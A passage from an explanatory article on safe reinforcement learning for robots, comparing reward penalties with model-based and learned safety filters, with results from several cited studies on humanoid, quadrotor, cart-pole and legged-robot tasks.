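| 0.01 | 0.607 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 |
| 0.15 | 0 |

Each figure is an average over three runs. The figures are consistent with three, two, one and none of the runs solving the task, so a poor learning rate seems to have made some runs fail completely rather than slightly lowering the return in all of them.

### Why designers still use penalties

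A penalty needs no model of the machine and works with any learning algorithm. It also adds no computation after training, whereas a model-based filter may have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. According to Kushwaha and Biron, filters with hand-designed barrier functions have worked for systems with up to about 20 or 30 state variables, while shaping and Lagrangian methods scale better. They consider soft penalties appropriate for training in simulation, for preferences that are not physical limits, and for violations from which the machine can recover, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

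Penalties also still guide the agent when it can no longer avoid a violation, whereas an ordinary filter has no solution in such states because no safe action exists. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a point mass that had to stay within a distance of 1 from the centre of a line. In 350 of 4,096 test runs, the mass started so close to the limit and so fast that even full braking could not keep it inside. On average, a PPO agent with a penalty weight of 100 overshot the limit no further than an agent with their learned filter did, and both did better than the other methods.

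### What direct enforcement can cost

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety filter's guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the filter's model. One remedy is to design the filter for a range of possible disturbances, but a wider range restricts the policy's actions more.

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly a filter can fail. On a cart-pole task, their baseline filter predicted several steps ahead with a linear model, while the simulated cart-pole was nonlinear. They added noise to the controller's commands and measured the share of steps that broke a constraint:

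| Task | Noise level | No filter | Model-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 5 | 78.7% | 0% |
| Hold position | 8 | 85.3% | Found no solution |
| Follow a moving target | 5 | 23.3% | 68.1% |
| Follow a moving target | 8 | 97.3% | Found no solution |

In the third row, the filter nearly tripled the number of violations. Yin and colleagues suggest that its short lookahead and design of intervening as little as possible could gradually steer the system into states from which it could not recover. The mismatch between the model and the simulator may also have contributed.

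Too much caution also reduces the return. Zhang and colleagues tested a barrier-based filter on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas, such as the space around a person. Without a filter, 80.4% of runs were safe. The filter's most cautious setting raised this to 99.95% but reduced the return by 14%, while its least cautious setting raised it to 94.8% and reduced the return by 2%.

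Predicting further ahead can make a safety critic less effective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trained critics to predict whether a four-legged robot would fall within a given number of steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions. The resulting interventions lowered the return and sometimes the success rate.

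### Filters that learn from penalties

Kushwaha and Biron recommend combining the two approaches, with a shaped reward during training and a hard filter when the machine is running. Some newer methods also use penalties to train the filter itself.

In *FAITH*, a safety critic $Q_h$ predicts the worst future violation after an action, assuming that a backup policy then limits the harm. A second network serves as the filter and learns to minimise

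$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The task policy trains with PPO through this filter, and its reward does not include a penalty for entering protected areas. If no action is safe, the loss still favors the least harmful one. With commands between −1 and 1 and $\lambda = 100$, a perfectly trained filter would choose an action whose predicted harm is within 0.04 of the lowest possible.

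The designer still has to choose a penalty weight, but setting it too high matters less here. On the point-mass task, all runs that started from recoverable states were safe at the standard weight. At half that weight, 99.99% were safe, and at a quarter, almost none were. Doubling the standard weight kept every run safe and barely lowered the return. The filter's loss balances the penalty only against staying close to the proposed action, so a large weight cannot directly train the policy to stop attempting its task.

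On a driving task from Safety-Gymnasium, *FAITH* had no violations, while every other method in the main comparison had some, including PPO with a penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and tested the safest of three late versions from each run. On the walking humanoid, *FAITH* matched the 99.95% safety of the most cautious barrier filter and kept 97% of the return achieved without a filter.

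The humanoid's reward also penalized contact forces, most heavily on its head and hands. The robot learned to shield these parts and fall away from the protected area when pushed hard. The filter thus kept the robot away from people, and the shaped reward helped it limit damage to itself.

Yin and colleagues train a filter with PPO and check it afterwards. The filter's reward combines several terms:

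- a constant penalty for each step that breaks a constraint
- a penalty that grows with the square of the correction
- a bonus for leaving the proposed action almost unchanged
- a bonus for every step the system keeps running
- a penalty if a severe violation ends the episode

The last two discourage the filter from ending episodes early to escape later penalties.

Instead of an ordinary neural network, they use a small optimisation problem whose constraints are learned. This structure makes a mathematical check possible. If the safe set contains all states $x$ with $Gx \le c$ and the machine follows the linear model $x' = Ax + Bu$, the filter $F$ is safe when

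$$\min_{x,\,\hat u}\;\min_i\; \big[c - G\,(Ax + B\,F(x,\hat u))\big]_i \;\ge\; 0$$

The minimum covers every safe state $x$, every proposed command $\hat u$ and every constraint $i$. The expression in brackets is the distance left to each limit after the next step. If it is never negative, the system can never leave the safe set. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so a program calculates a lower bound. A bound of zero or more proves that the filter is safe, but a negative bound is inconclusive.

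This filter can be trained without a model, but verifying it requires one. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly, although about ten solver iterations were enough in the experiments. In the published measurements, the filter had no violations at any noise level, while an ordinary network trained by reinforcement learning as a filter still broke constraints on up to 17.7% of steps.

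Yun and colleagues guarantee safety without verifying the learned network. They first train a backup policy to bring the machine quickly to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. The filter then simulates the backup policy from the current state and permits only actions after which the backup policy can still reach that region. A poorly trained backup policy makes the filter more cautious but not unsafe, because the filter relies only on recoveries that succeed in the simulation. In tests on a simulated quadrotor and a simple vehicle, the method was safe in every run and collected more reward than all the methods they compared it with.

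Other combinations improve safety in practice but don't prove it. The four-legged robot's filter uses several safety critics, and the policy has a loss term that draws its actions towards the filtered ones. This combination succeeded more often under noise and pushes than plain PPO or a one-step learned barrier. The filter makes smaller corrections when its critics disagree. With a penalty of 1 on relaxing the constraint and a gradient of length 1, a standard deviation of 1 between the critics halves the correction. This avoids large interventions based on unreliable predictions, but critics often disagree most in unfamiliar states, where the robot may need the most help.

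In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025) train a network that multiplies each part of the action by a factor between 0 and 1. On tasks where robots had to run within a speed limit, this reduced violations by a factor of up to 126 compared with PPO with a PID-controlled penalty weight. Some violations remained, with a total safety cost of 412 over a million steps in one test, rising to 849 with strong noise in the sensors and motors. The method also relies on smaller commands being safer. That often holds for a speed limit, but a drone flying towards a wall needs a large command to brake.

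| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | The system stays safe at every step | Known deterministic model, verified recovery region, start within reach of that region, sufficiently fast control |
| Yin and colleagues | The system stays safe if the filter passes the check | Known linear model, exact solution at every step |
| Zhang and colleagues | None for the trained filter | A perfect filter would preserve the best safe return |
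| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* | None | Relies on accurate learned predictions |
| Dawood and colleagues | None | Relies on accurate cost estimates and on smaller commands being safer |

Without a proof, confidence depends on the amount of testing. If an agent completes 100 independent episodes without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% per episode at the 95% confidence level. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation, by comparison, treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only at a probability of one in a billion.
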